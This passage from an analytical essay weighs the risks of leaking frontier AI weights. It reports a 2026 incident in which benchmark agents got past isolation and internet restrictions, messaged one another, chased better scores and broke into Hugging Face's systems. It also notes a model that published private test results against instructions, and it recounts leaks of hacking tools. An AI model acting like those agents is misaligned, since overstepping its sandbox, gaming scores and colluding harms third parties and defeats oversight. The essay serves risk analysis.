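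The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best-documented case of models acting against their developer's intentions outside the developer's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. It ran the models as agents, which could use tools and take many actions in a row without a person directing each one. The benchmark has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved.

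The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found ways around both restrictions, left messages for one another and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did a smaller part.

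OpenAI attributes the behaviour to four patterns. The agents cheated to get a better score, kept going on tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission, and took up goals from other agents' messages. Most of them already had the correct answer to their task, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scoring system to require more. They were wrong, so the attack did not improve their scores. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents were misaligned but showed no sign of malice, and they still caused a serious breach.

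The incident also gives a rough idea of how much safeguards outside the weights can matter. OpenAI had left its production safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. It later built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure that is out of bounds, and found that adding the system prompt and surrounding software from its commercial products could reduce this tendency by more than a factor of 100. The figure comes from OpenAI's own experiments, which its technical report calls preliminary, and applies to one kind of task. The weights include neither the prompt nor the software, so someone who ran the same model from a leaked file would start from roughly the conditions that produced the July attack.

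In its technical report, OpenAI describes how it shut the models down:

- On 19 July a security alert led staff to investigate. They soon stopped the ExploitGym tests that were running, and on 20 July they blocked the benchmark from running at all.
- By 23 July they had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked its weights.
- On 25 July they stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it.
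- On 29 July they shut down one more version from the same family, which had seen little use and which they had found only after the main shutdown.

OpenAI also moved the saved versions of the model into restricted storage and removed the copies it found elsewhere in its research systems. Even with its own records and full control of its computers, the company needed ten days from the first alert to find and stop the last version it reported. After a leak, nobody would have a list of the copies or the authority to switch them off.

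OpenAI's records also helped trace the attack. When Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind it. On 20 July the two companies compared their findings, including credentials that appeared in both investigations, and concluded that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible. If strangers had been running the model from leaked weights, Hugging Face could still have driven the agents out of its systems, but it would have had no developer to compare findings with.

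None of this means that OpenAI handled the incident well. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several earlier signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, another alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were exchanging messages, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it improved that system with hindsight, so this test favours it.

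According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the agents' behaviour, but only between 7 and 13 July. The account of the shutdown therefore rests on OpenAI's word.

Given these failures, an insider could reasonably object that a developer's ability to stop a dangerous model does little good if the developer ignores the warnings. But a leak doesn't transfer that ability to anyone more responsible. The company would keep running its own copy, and neither it nor a regulator could stop the new ones. An insider who thinks OpenAI should have stopped the tests in June has good reason to pass the June alert to someone who could make the company act, and that person wouldn't need the weights to use it.

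Some developers do correct a model once they take a problem seriously. Transformer describes a separate case in which an unreleased OpenAI model ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI withdrew the model, recorded its misbehaviour, improved the safeguards and put it back into internal use. OpenAI didn't tell the public for at least ten weeks, which supports complaints about secrecy, but it could correct the model because it held every copy.

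### Whether defenders gain too

Many people in the industry would reject the assumption that spreading a capable model mainly helps attackers. The best-known statement of their case is the open-weights letter of 24 July 2026, which Microsoft organised. It had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 by 3 August. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) preserves the first version. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, notes that OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign.

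Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that a developer loses control of weights once they are public, and that altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. It still opposes a ban on open weights, because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. It also argues that if many teams can examine a model, they will find more of its flaws and develop better safeguards. Closed models, it says, can fail in ways that outsiders don't notice, and if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure.

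Hugging Face's investigation of the July attack is the most concrete evidence for this view. The company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. After the safeguards on hosted models blocked the work, it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI analysis did in hours what would usually take days, and that running the model in-house kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials from leaving the company. The company advises other defenders to have such a model ready before they need it.

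The case shows that safeguards can get in the way of legitimate users during an emergency, and that an open-weight model can solve the problem. It is much less informative about leaks, because GLM-5.2's developer had published the model and Hugging Face reconstructed the attack without the weights of the models that carried it out. Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

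Researchers also benefit from open weights. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's release of R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. An insider who believes that a developer is hiding a model's faults might hope for the same from a leak, and outsiders with the weights would probably find some of those faults. But their findings would be less useful because nobody could repair the faults in every leaked copy. Outside evaluators can also examine a model on the developer's premises, though the narrow terms OpenAI set for METR and Redwood show that this access depends heavily on the company's goodwill, which is a reason to press for wider access.

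Dario Amodei answered the industry letter three days later in a post on Anthropic's website. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely.

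Amodei's main example was biology. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would take several years of operational work even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. A defender with the same model might design a vaccine sooner, but would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to people, steps an attacker does not face.

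The second half of this argument is stronger than the first. Everyone has seen how long it takes to vaccinate a population, but Amodei's post offers no evidence that any existing model can provide the help he describes. The companies' tests in 2025 neither confirmed that possibility nor ruled it out. Attackers have less of an advantage in cybersecurity, because a software owner can use the same model to find a flaw and can often fix it far faster than anyone can produce a vaccine. Whether openness favours attackers or defenders probably varies by field, so a general claim either way is hard to defend.

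Both sides of the dispute have money at stake. The signatories include companies that sell the chips and cloud services that open-weight models run on, and Anthropic sells access to models it hosts, though Amodei says he has never sought protection from competition. Casper and colleagues, who include a Hugging Face employee and prominent critics of rapid AI development, consider it unclear how much more risk open-weight models create than closed ones. They think some models could enable serious misuse if their weights were public, and others could concentrate power if they stayed closed.

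Amodei proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. He allows that new training methods may make open weights safer. A leak skips that test, and an insider who leaks out of fear tends to choose a model that already seems dangerous. The industry letter gives a leaker little support, because its signatories defended developers' freedom to publish their own models and listed the possibility of a breach among the weaknesses of closed models.

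A developer that keeps the weights can let defenders use a model before attackers get it. Anthropic did so with Mythos 5, and OpenAI has a similar programme. These programmes leave out most of the organisations that might need them. Even Hugging Face, one of the best-known companies in the field, was admitted to OpenAI's programme only after the July attack. A leak would give the model to the defenders who had been left out, but attackers would get it on the same day.

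## Who could run a leaked model, and how much sooner

Attackers and defenders might download a leaked frontier model on the same day, but they would need large computers to run it. Companies rarely disclose the size of their closed models, so the best public guide to their size is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 and describes as the first open-weight model of its size.

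The model's page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives it 2.8 trillion weights at four bits each. Eight bits make a byte, so the file takes up

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

Anyone can buy a disk that holds K3's 1.4 terabytes of weights, but to answer at a useful speed, the model needs them in the fast memory of specialised chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, has 1.13 terabytes, which is too little for the weights alone. Thunder Compute, a company that rents out chips, puts the requirement at about 1.56 terabytes. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), from the chip rental company Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips. Newer chips make the memory requirement somewhat easier to meet. Dell's hosted copy of Moonshot's page lists as compatible a server with Nvidia's B300 chips, which each have about twice as much memory as an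 H200.

A user could in principle read the weights from a disk as the model needs them. K3 consists largely of 896 groups of weights, known as experts, and uses only 16 of them for each token, so it needs just 104 billion weights, or 52 gigabytes, at a time. But the selection changes from one token to the next, so the whole file has to be available. A fast consumer disk reads around seven gigabytes a second. At that rate, each token takes about seven seconds and a 750-word answer takes about two hours. The hobbyist who ran LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi in 2023 got about the same speed. That is far too slow for the uses that worry security specialists. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, allowed up to 100 million tokens for a single attempt at a simulated network attack.

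### Who could use the file at once

| Recipient | What it could do at once | What would hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| State with large data centres | Run many copies in secret | The number of chips it can spare |
| Rival developer | Run, test and retrain the model | Legal risk, and chips busy with its own models |
| Cloud host | Sell access to other people | Law and reputation |
| Well-funded criminal group | Rent machines and run a few copies | Money, skill and the risk of discovery |
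| Individual | Store the file | The need for a host or a smaller version |

States and rival developers already run models of this size, but chips limit how much they could do with a leaked one. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks the chips to match OpenAI's prices. But a state that wants the model for spying or sabotage needs only enough chips for its own teams. Chinese developers are better placed than Russian ones, though Blablová and Rahman report in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that the largest of them still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

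Organisations without chips can rent them. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that researches global risks, reports that they had rented about 300 servers there to train a model. If each server held eight chips, they had more than 35 times as many chips as Moonshot recommends for running K3. American rules stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but let those companies rent the same chips abroad.

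A criminal group could do this on a smaller scale. If a chip rents for $3 an hour, 64 of them cost $192 an hour, which a successful ransomware gang could afford. The gang would also need someone who could set up the model, and a rental company that didn't ask what the chips were for.

Cloud hosts make the biggest difference to everyone else. Some install a model once and charge customers for each token, so customers need no chips or technical skill. At the advertised prices UK AISI used, a 100-million-token attack attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Reputable hosts would probably refuse a leaked model, since its owner could sue them. But a single host in a country that tolerated the business could serve customers anywhere. It might also keep no record of their requests. Some legitimate hosts already offer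 this, and according to *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, people who run private AI tests choose such hosts to keep their questions secret.

### Smaller models made from larger ones

Individuals could also wait for a smaller version. Distillation trains a small model on a large model's outputs, which can transfer part of the large model's ability to one that runs on cheaper hardware. Developers do this with their own models, and one researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected companies to keep their largest models private and distil them into cheaper ones for customers.

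Anyone with leaked weights and enough chips could do the same. They could ask the model as many questions as they liked without an account for the developer to ban. They could also see the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is more useful for training a student model than the finished text. Even without this help, *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. A leak would probably shorten that wait, but nobody has measured by how much.

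Sources disagree about how much of a model's ability distillation can transfer. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the US Senate that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using it to extract capabilities from American models. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect Chinese models to be about 13 months behind American ones based on computing power alone, but that they are about six and a half months behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half of the gap. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that the effect is oversold. He accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a good start in reasoning, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress.

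Hacking may be one of the skills that distillation transfers poorly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, while the leading American models averaged about 76%. It suggests that distillation may explain the difference. One plausible reason is that the filters on hosted models block many of the exchanges a copier would need. If so, a leak would give rivals and criminals a skill they can't easily get by copying a hosted model's answers.

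### How far open-weight models trail

The harm from a leak depends partly on how soon the recipients would have had an equally capable model anyway. If open-weight models match a closed model five months after its release, a leak on release day gives the public that capability five months early. Researchers have measured this lag in several ways.

Using an index that combines many capability tests, Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in October 2025. The gap in scores was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model 3.4 months older.

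UK AISI tested only hacking, using 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer attacks on simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On the longer attacks, it did about as well as a model released almost seven months earlier, though UK AISI trusts that result less because it rests on fewer tests. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

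| Measured by | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General capability | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| 80,000 Hours | Chinese models against American ones | About 6.5 months |
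| *How far behind are open models* | Public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private tests | 8 to 10 months |

The last two rows suggest that the shorter figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or fail to keep the answers out of its training data. Both are less likely with a test they have never seen. *How far behind are open models* notes that private tests may overstate the lag, because the outside hosts that testers use for private questions sometimes run open-weight models slightly badly. The sources also disagree about the trend. UK AISI saw the lag in hacking shrink, while the LessWrong analysis found that the overall lag had grown since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

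All of these figures measure gaps that open-weight models have already closed. An insider needs to know how long open-weight models will take to match the model that might leak, which nobody can measure in advance. Epoch AI found that Chinese models, which include most of the leading open-weight ones, have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. UK AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would soon repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

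In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 still trailed the best American models in cyber tests. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, gave K3 a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On the 41 ExploitBench tasks, K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. The testers had switched off safeguards around the American models to measure what they could do, so the comparison is fairly close to one between an open-weight model and a leaked one.

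### The months before release

The lag is usually measured from the day a closed model goes on sale, but its developer has the model earlier. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible public release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and other improvements before releasing GPT-4 in 2023.

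If a model leaked before release, outsiders would get its capability sooner by the months left until release plus the time open-weight models would then take to catch up. For example, if it leaked three months before its planned release and open-weight models matched it five months after that release, outsiders would get the capability eight months early. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) similarly argues that a rival trying to reach the frontier by theft has to steal an internal model, because a released model is already months old.

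Some models have no planned release. Of 20 researchers who gave a clear answer in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. Leaking one of these models would make its capability available to outsiders sooner, but we don't know how much sooner. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that it may be especially hard to assess what unreleased models can do, and therefore what harm their theft could cause. Defenders would have the same difficulty after a leak, and might not have heard of the model until attackers had it.

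### Twenty actors and a small monthly risk

A simple calculation shows why a few months could matter. Suppose that 20 of the recipients are able to cause a disaster with a leaked model, and that each has a 0.1% chance of doing so in any month. If their chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster in five months is

1 − 0.999^(20 × 5) ≈ 9.5%.

Over eight months, the probability is 1 − 0.999^(20 × 8), or about 15%. The calculation covers only the months before open-weight models catch up, because after that the 20 actors would have the capability even without the leak.

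Both inputs are invented, and the monthly chance in particular could be wrong by a factor of ten or more:

| Monthly chance per actor | 2 months early | 5 months early | 8 months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.9% | 9.5% | 15% |
| 1% | 33% | 63% | 80% |

Independence is the least realistic assumption. All 20 actors have the same model, so if it is useless for causing a disaster, it is useless to all of them. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the model is good enough, and that if it is, each actor's monthly chance of causing a disaster is 1%. The average for each actor is still 0.1%, but the probability of at least one disaster falls to 6.3% over five months and 8% over eight. In the extreme case, where the 20 either all succeed in the same month or all fail, the five-month probability is only 0.5%, but success would mean 20 disasters at once. The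 expected number of disasters over five months is 0.1 in all three versions, so an insider who cares about the total harm should not be much reassured by the lower probabilities.

The monthly chance would also change over time. Recipients need time to find chips and learn what the model can do. If nobody could cause a disaster in the first two months, the probability would fall to 5.8% for a model leaked five months early and 11% for one leaked eight months early. But as hosts and smaller versions appeared, more actors would be able to use the model.

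### What defenders do with the time

UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has the same capability. Delaney and Acharya propose using the months before release in the same way. Defenders appear to have made some use of the lag in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos and signs that AI is finding them at scale.

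In this calculation, a leak adds about nine percentage points to the probability of a disaster whether or not defenders prepare. Suppose that five months of preparation would halve each actor's monthly chance of causing a disaster, from 0.1% to 0.05%, and consider the first ten months after a model's release. Without a leak, attackers get the capability in the sixth month, when targets are prepared, and the probability of a disaster is 4.9%. With a leak on release day, attackers also have the first five months, when targets are unprepared, and the probability rises to 13.9%. If defenders never prepared, the figures would be 9.5% and 18.1%.

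The leak does more damage if it interrupts the preparation. Defenders who spent those five months dealing with attacks might not make the repairs. The chance per actor would then stay at 0.1%, and the leak would raise the probability from 4.9% to 18.1%. A leak could also help the preparation by giving the model to defenders who had no access before. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports both views. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

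Recent evidence suggests that fixing software flaws is itself risky when attackers have a good model. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but Firefox had not yet delivered them to users. Defenders therefore need time to find and fix a flaw, and then to get the fix onto people's computers before attackers work out what it repairs. In biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years, a few extra months would help much less.

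### The objection that open models catch up anyway

If open-weight models are only a few months behind, an insider could argue that a leak hardly matters, because the public would soon get the same capability from developers who meant to release it. The objection is serious, and by October 2026 a good deal of evidence supported it. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded from K3's debut that China could close the gap quickly even if American companies pulled ahead again. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that K3 and GLM-5.3 could do many of the coding tasks and longer independent jobs that had made Anthropic's fortune.

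Moonshot's own results support this. K3 scored 67.5 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, against 67 for GPT-5.5, 70 for Claude Fable 5 and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, it scored within a point of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparisons with Fable 5 favour K3 a little, because the published version of Fable 5 doesn't always run at full strength. Moonshot notes that Fable 5 dropped to a fallback on 35% of tasks in one long coding test.

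The objection does limit how much harm anyone can blame on a leak, because a leak can't be responsible for attacks that would have happened later with an open-weight model. For the same reason, Banerjee doubts that stolen weights are worth much to a buyer if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. But he thinks an unreleased model is worth considerably more if it speeds up AI research.

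But open-weight models can catch up overall and still lag in the ability the insider fears. K3 nearly matched the best closed models at ordinary programming but was far behind them at hacking. An insider is more likely to be alarmed by something other models can't yet do than by skill at ordinary programming, and open-weight models may take longer than the average lag to match it.

The lag isn't fixed, either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether followers can stay close to the frontier by imitation and by hiring talented people. It concludes "probably not", despite examples of fast imitation such as a small academic team that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Governments can also lengthen the lag. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*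 reports that Amodei has called for tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. He has a commercial interest in both measures because they would slow his competitors, but they would delay dangerous open-weight models for the same reason. The developer of a comparable model might also decide not to publish it, so an insider can't assume that the capability would have become public anyway.

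If the objection is right, and a leak changes little because everyone will soon have an equally capable model, then the leak also does little for the insider's aims. It barely weakens a company's control over that capability, and it gives researchers little that they wouldn't soon get from an open-weight release. If the leak does change a great deal, it does so by giving people the capability months sooner, including those who would misuse it.

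This dilemma oversimplifies some cases. A leak could do a great deal of good and some harm, and an insider might accept a 9.5% chance of disaster to prevent something worse. The dilemma rules out only a leak that is both important and harmless, so the insider still has to weigh the benefits against the harms. It also treats equally capable models as interchangeable, but someone who wants to know whether a particular model deceives its users can't find out by studying another company's open-weight model. They could find out from test results or from outside examiners with access to the model.

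The political effect of a leak may also depend little on the capability it releases. A leak could frighten legislators even if a similar model was due in a month, because people react to the surprise and to the evidence that a company has lost control. Moonshot's K3 had large political effects without reaching the frontier in the most dangerous skills. According to Axios, its debut prompted the industry's letter in defence of open weights, while the Trump administration weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese companies it accused of distillation. Within days of the release, Washington was arguing about Chinese competition as much as about safety.

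## What happened when hacking tools were leaked

Three times between 2015 and 2022, someone published the working attack software of a secretive organisation. These leaks are some of the best available evidence on how fast a dangerous capability reaches people the leaker did not choose. Two of them also contained large numbers of internal documents, so we can compare how people used the documents with how they used the tools.

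Much of the software consisted of exploits, which are programs that use flaws in other software to get into computers. The maker of the flawed software can fix the flaw with an update, called a patch, but each user has to install it.

### Hacking Team's exploits

Hacking Team was a company in Milan that sold spyware to governments. On 5 July 2015 an attacker known as Phineas Fisher announced a break-in and published about 400 gigabytes of the company's files. Motherboard reported that Fisher later wrote that this was all it took to bring down a company and "stop its abuses against human rights". Fisher was an outsider, but the motive resembled that of a safety-motivated insider.

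The files included an exploit for a flaw, unknown to Adobe, in its Flash Player, which most web browsers then used to show video and games. *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits* (Patricia, 2015) used data from the security company F-Secure to show that attacks on Flash began to rise on 6 July, one day after the leak. Criminals soon added the exploit to six exploit kits, packages that infect the computers of people who visit a malicious web page. Some of the kits had it before Adobe released a patch on 8 July, and one was using it to install ransomware, according to SecurityWeek. The security company Malwarebytes, quoted in Security Affairs' *Hacking Team exploits in the wild*, suspected that Hacking Team's own detailed instructions had helped the criminals move so quickly.

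Spies began using the leaked exploits almost as quickly. A group that researchers believe is Chinese sent emails carrying the exploit just as Adobe was preparing the patch, SecurityWeek reported. By 10 July the espionage group Sednit was using the leaked exploits against institutions in eastern Europe, according to WeLiveSecurity's *Sednit APT Group Meets Hacking Team* (2015). In *The Italian Connection*, Moran and Koehl (2015) found that someone had built at least two tools for turning the leaked Flash exploits into attacks and shared them among several spying operations, probably in China.

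Attackers were using at least one of the exploits before it leaked. Trend Micro's *The Hacking Team Leak, Zero-Days, Patches, and More Zero-Days* (2015) links to research that tied the first Flash exploit to attacks in Korea and Japan on 1 July, four days before the leak. The leaked files also exposed an Internet Explorer flaw, but Trend Micro knew of no attacks that had used it by the time Microsoft patched it.

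### The spyware's later users

Hacking Team warned that terrorists and extortionists could now use its spyware against anyone, according to ANSA's *HackingTeam software out of control* (2015). Pedro Vilaça, a researcher who analyses malware, dismissed this as public relations. He told Motherboard that such people already had plenty of tools, and that antivirus companies could now update their products to detect the spyware.

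Vilaça was right about antivirus software, but a new group still tried to use the spyware. WithSecure's white paper *Callisto Group* (2017) reports that in early 2016 the group sent it to military personnel, officials, think tanks and journalists in Europe and the South Caucasus, simply using the ready-made installers from the leak. The paper reports no known infections and says most antivirus programs would probably have blocked the attempt. Britain's National Crime Agency has since published the official British assessment that the group is almost certainly subordinate to the FSB, Russia's security service. Fisher had attacked Hacking Team for helping governments spy on journalists, but within a year of the leak, a group that targeted journalists had the company's software.

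Another part of the leak first surfaced in an attack four years later. This code hides in the firmware, the software that starts a computer, so it survives even if the hard drive is replaced. Kaspersky's *MosaicRegressor* describes a spying campaign against diplomats and charities with links to North Korea. Only two of the several dozen victims had the firmware code, both in 2019, and Kaspersky had seen no earlier use of it. Anyone could download the code, so this small number suggests that hard-to-use tools spread slowly even when they are free.

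### What Hacking Team's documents achieved

Citizen Lab (2015), a research group in Toronto, had been investigating Hacking Team since 2012 and had traced its government clients to 21 countries. The company publicly questioned the research, but its leaked emails confirmed every country that Citizen Lab had named and revealed others. The emails also showed that the company knew the Ethiopian government had used its product against journalists and continued to serve that government.

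The effect of this proof on the company is less clear. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the campaign group sent Citizen Lab's findings to the Italian government in 2014, and the government then made Hacking Team apply for permission for each export. The company lobbied against the rule and received a general licence in April 2015. The leak three months later "seemed to have no effect" on that licence.

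Italy revoked Hacking Team's licence in spring 2016, after Giulio Regeni, an Italian student, was tortured and murdered in Egypt. The ministry cited "changed political circumstances" in some of the company's markets, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Democracy Digest's *Hacking Team penalized for Regeni murder*. Press attention after the leak may have contributed. But outside research by Citizen Lab had already led to a stricter rule for a time, and an inquiry by United Nations investigators had led the company to cancel its contract with Sudan, neither of which required anyone to publish an exploit.

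Hacking Team's business also survived the leak. Claudio Guarnieri, a Citizen Lab researcher, predicted in 2015 that the company would probably resurface, and it did, as Memento Labs. Kaspersky (2025) connected Memento Labs' spyware to attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus. The Record's *Italian-made spyware spotted in breaches of Russian, Belarusian systems* notes that Kaspersky could not determine who had commissioned the attacks.

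### Shadow Brokers: a patch a month early

In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large set of attack tools for Microsoft products. CISA's *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) gives the date as 14 April. Researchers widely attribute the tools to the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency. The case shows what other people do with powerful tools once they are public. It can't show how well a principled leaker's plan works out, because nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or what they wanted.

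Unlike Adobe's users, Microsoft's users could get fixes for most of the flaws before the leak. Microsoft reviewed twelve of the exploits on the day of the leak in *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017). It had already fixed the flaws behind nine of them, and the other three didn't work on any product version it still supported. An update on 14 March had fixed the flaws behind four of the exploits, including EternalBlue, the most important one. Engadget's *Microsoft says it already patched 'Shadow Brokers' NSA leaks* (2017) noted that the group had listed its tools in January, so the NSA probably expected the release. Microsoft credited nobody with reporting the flaws, which left it unclear whether the NSA had warned the company.

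The danger looked manageable because a patch was available. In *ETERNALBLUE*, Ullrich (2017) explained that the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, was leaving its public threat level at green for that reason.

The ransomware WannaCry began to spread on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. It used EternalBlue to move from one computer to the next without anyone opening a file. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals had to turn patients away. Estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions of dollars to about $4 billion. NotPetya followed on 27 June. It was built to destroy data in Ukraine, but it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

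| | Hacking Team's first Flash exploit | EternalBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Leak | 5 July 2015 | 14 April 2017 |
| Patch | 8 July 2015, 3 days after the leak | 14 March 2017, 31 days before the leak |
| First mass attacks | From 6 July 2015, 1 day after the leak | 12 May 2017, 28 days after the leak |

EternalBlue did far more damage than the Flash exploit, even though defenders had the patch for it early. One reason is that WannaCry could spread by itself, whereas a Flash attack needed a victim to open a web page. The other is that many organisations hadn't installed the patch, or were using versions of Windows so old that Microsoft no longer issued patches for them. According to Trend Micro, Microsoft patched some of these, such as Windows XP, only after WannaCry had struck. There were still enough unprotected computers for NotPetya to spread 105 days after the original patch. NotPetya also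 stole passwords, so one unpatched machine could endanger patched ones on the same network.

The leak was only partly to blame for these losses. The United States attributes WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to Russian military intelligence. Both countries have skilled hackers who could have studied Microsoft's patch, worked out what flaw it fixed, and built their own exploit. No one knows how long that would have taken, but the leak made the work unnecessary.

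### Conti's chats and source code

Conti was a ransomware gang with at least 700 corporate victims, according to Check Point's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group Paint Picture of a Surprisingly Normal Tech* (2022). When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the gang publicly took Russia's side. On 27 February, a new Twitter account began publishing the gang's internal chats. A Ukrainian angered by the gang's declaration reportedly ran the account, according to Silent Push's *Consequences*.

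The first batch held more than 60,000 messages (Constantinescu, 2022, *Ukrainian Researcher Leaks Conti Ransomware Source Code*), and the total later reached about 170,000. Investigators got the gang's Bitcoin addresses, email addresses and the names of the servers it used to control infected machines (ITPro, *Conti source code leaked by Ukrainian researcher*). Rapid7 (2022) found that Conti ran job interviews with coding exercises and salary negotiations, and that one conversation pointed to FSB involvement. Other messages showed the gang using front companies to request product demonstrations from security firms (The Hacker News, *Conti Ransomware Gang's Internal Chats Leaked Online After Siding With Russia*).

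Leaking the chats also disrupted the gang. The leak continued for days, so researchers could watch members respond by wiping records, deleting servers and moving to other chat systems. But Conti was already in trouble, according to Check Point, quoted in PCrisk's *Conti Ransomware Source Code Leaked*. Its leader had gone silent in mid-January, wages were a problem, and a few days before the leak a manager had told everyone to take a break. The leak may therefore only have hastened the gang's end. Conti gave up its name in May 2022, and its members moved to other gangs.

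The same person then published the source code of Conti's ransomware in a password-protected archive. The leaker may have meant the password to keep criminals out, but TechRadar's *Conti ransomware source code leaked by Ukrainian researcher* reports that another researcher soon cracked it and opened the code to everyone. Weeks later the leaker released a newer version, and Tech Newsday's *More Conti Ransomware Source Code Leaked In Revenge Mission* reports that anyone could work out its password from the leaker's own tweets.

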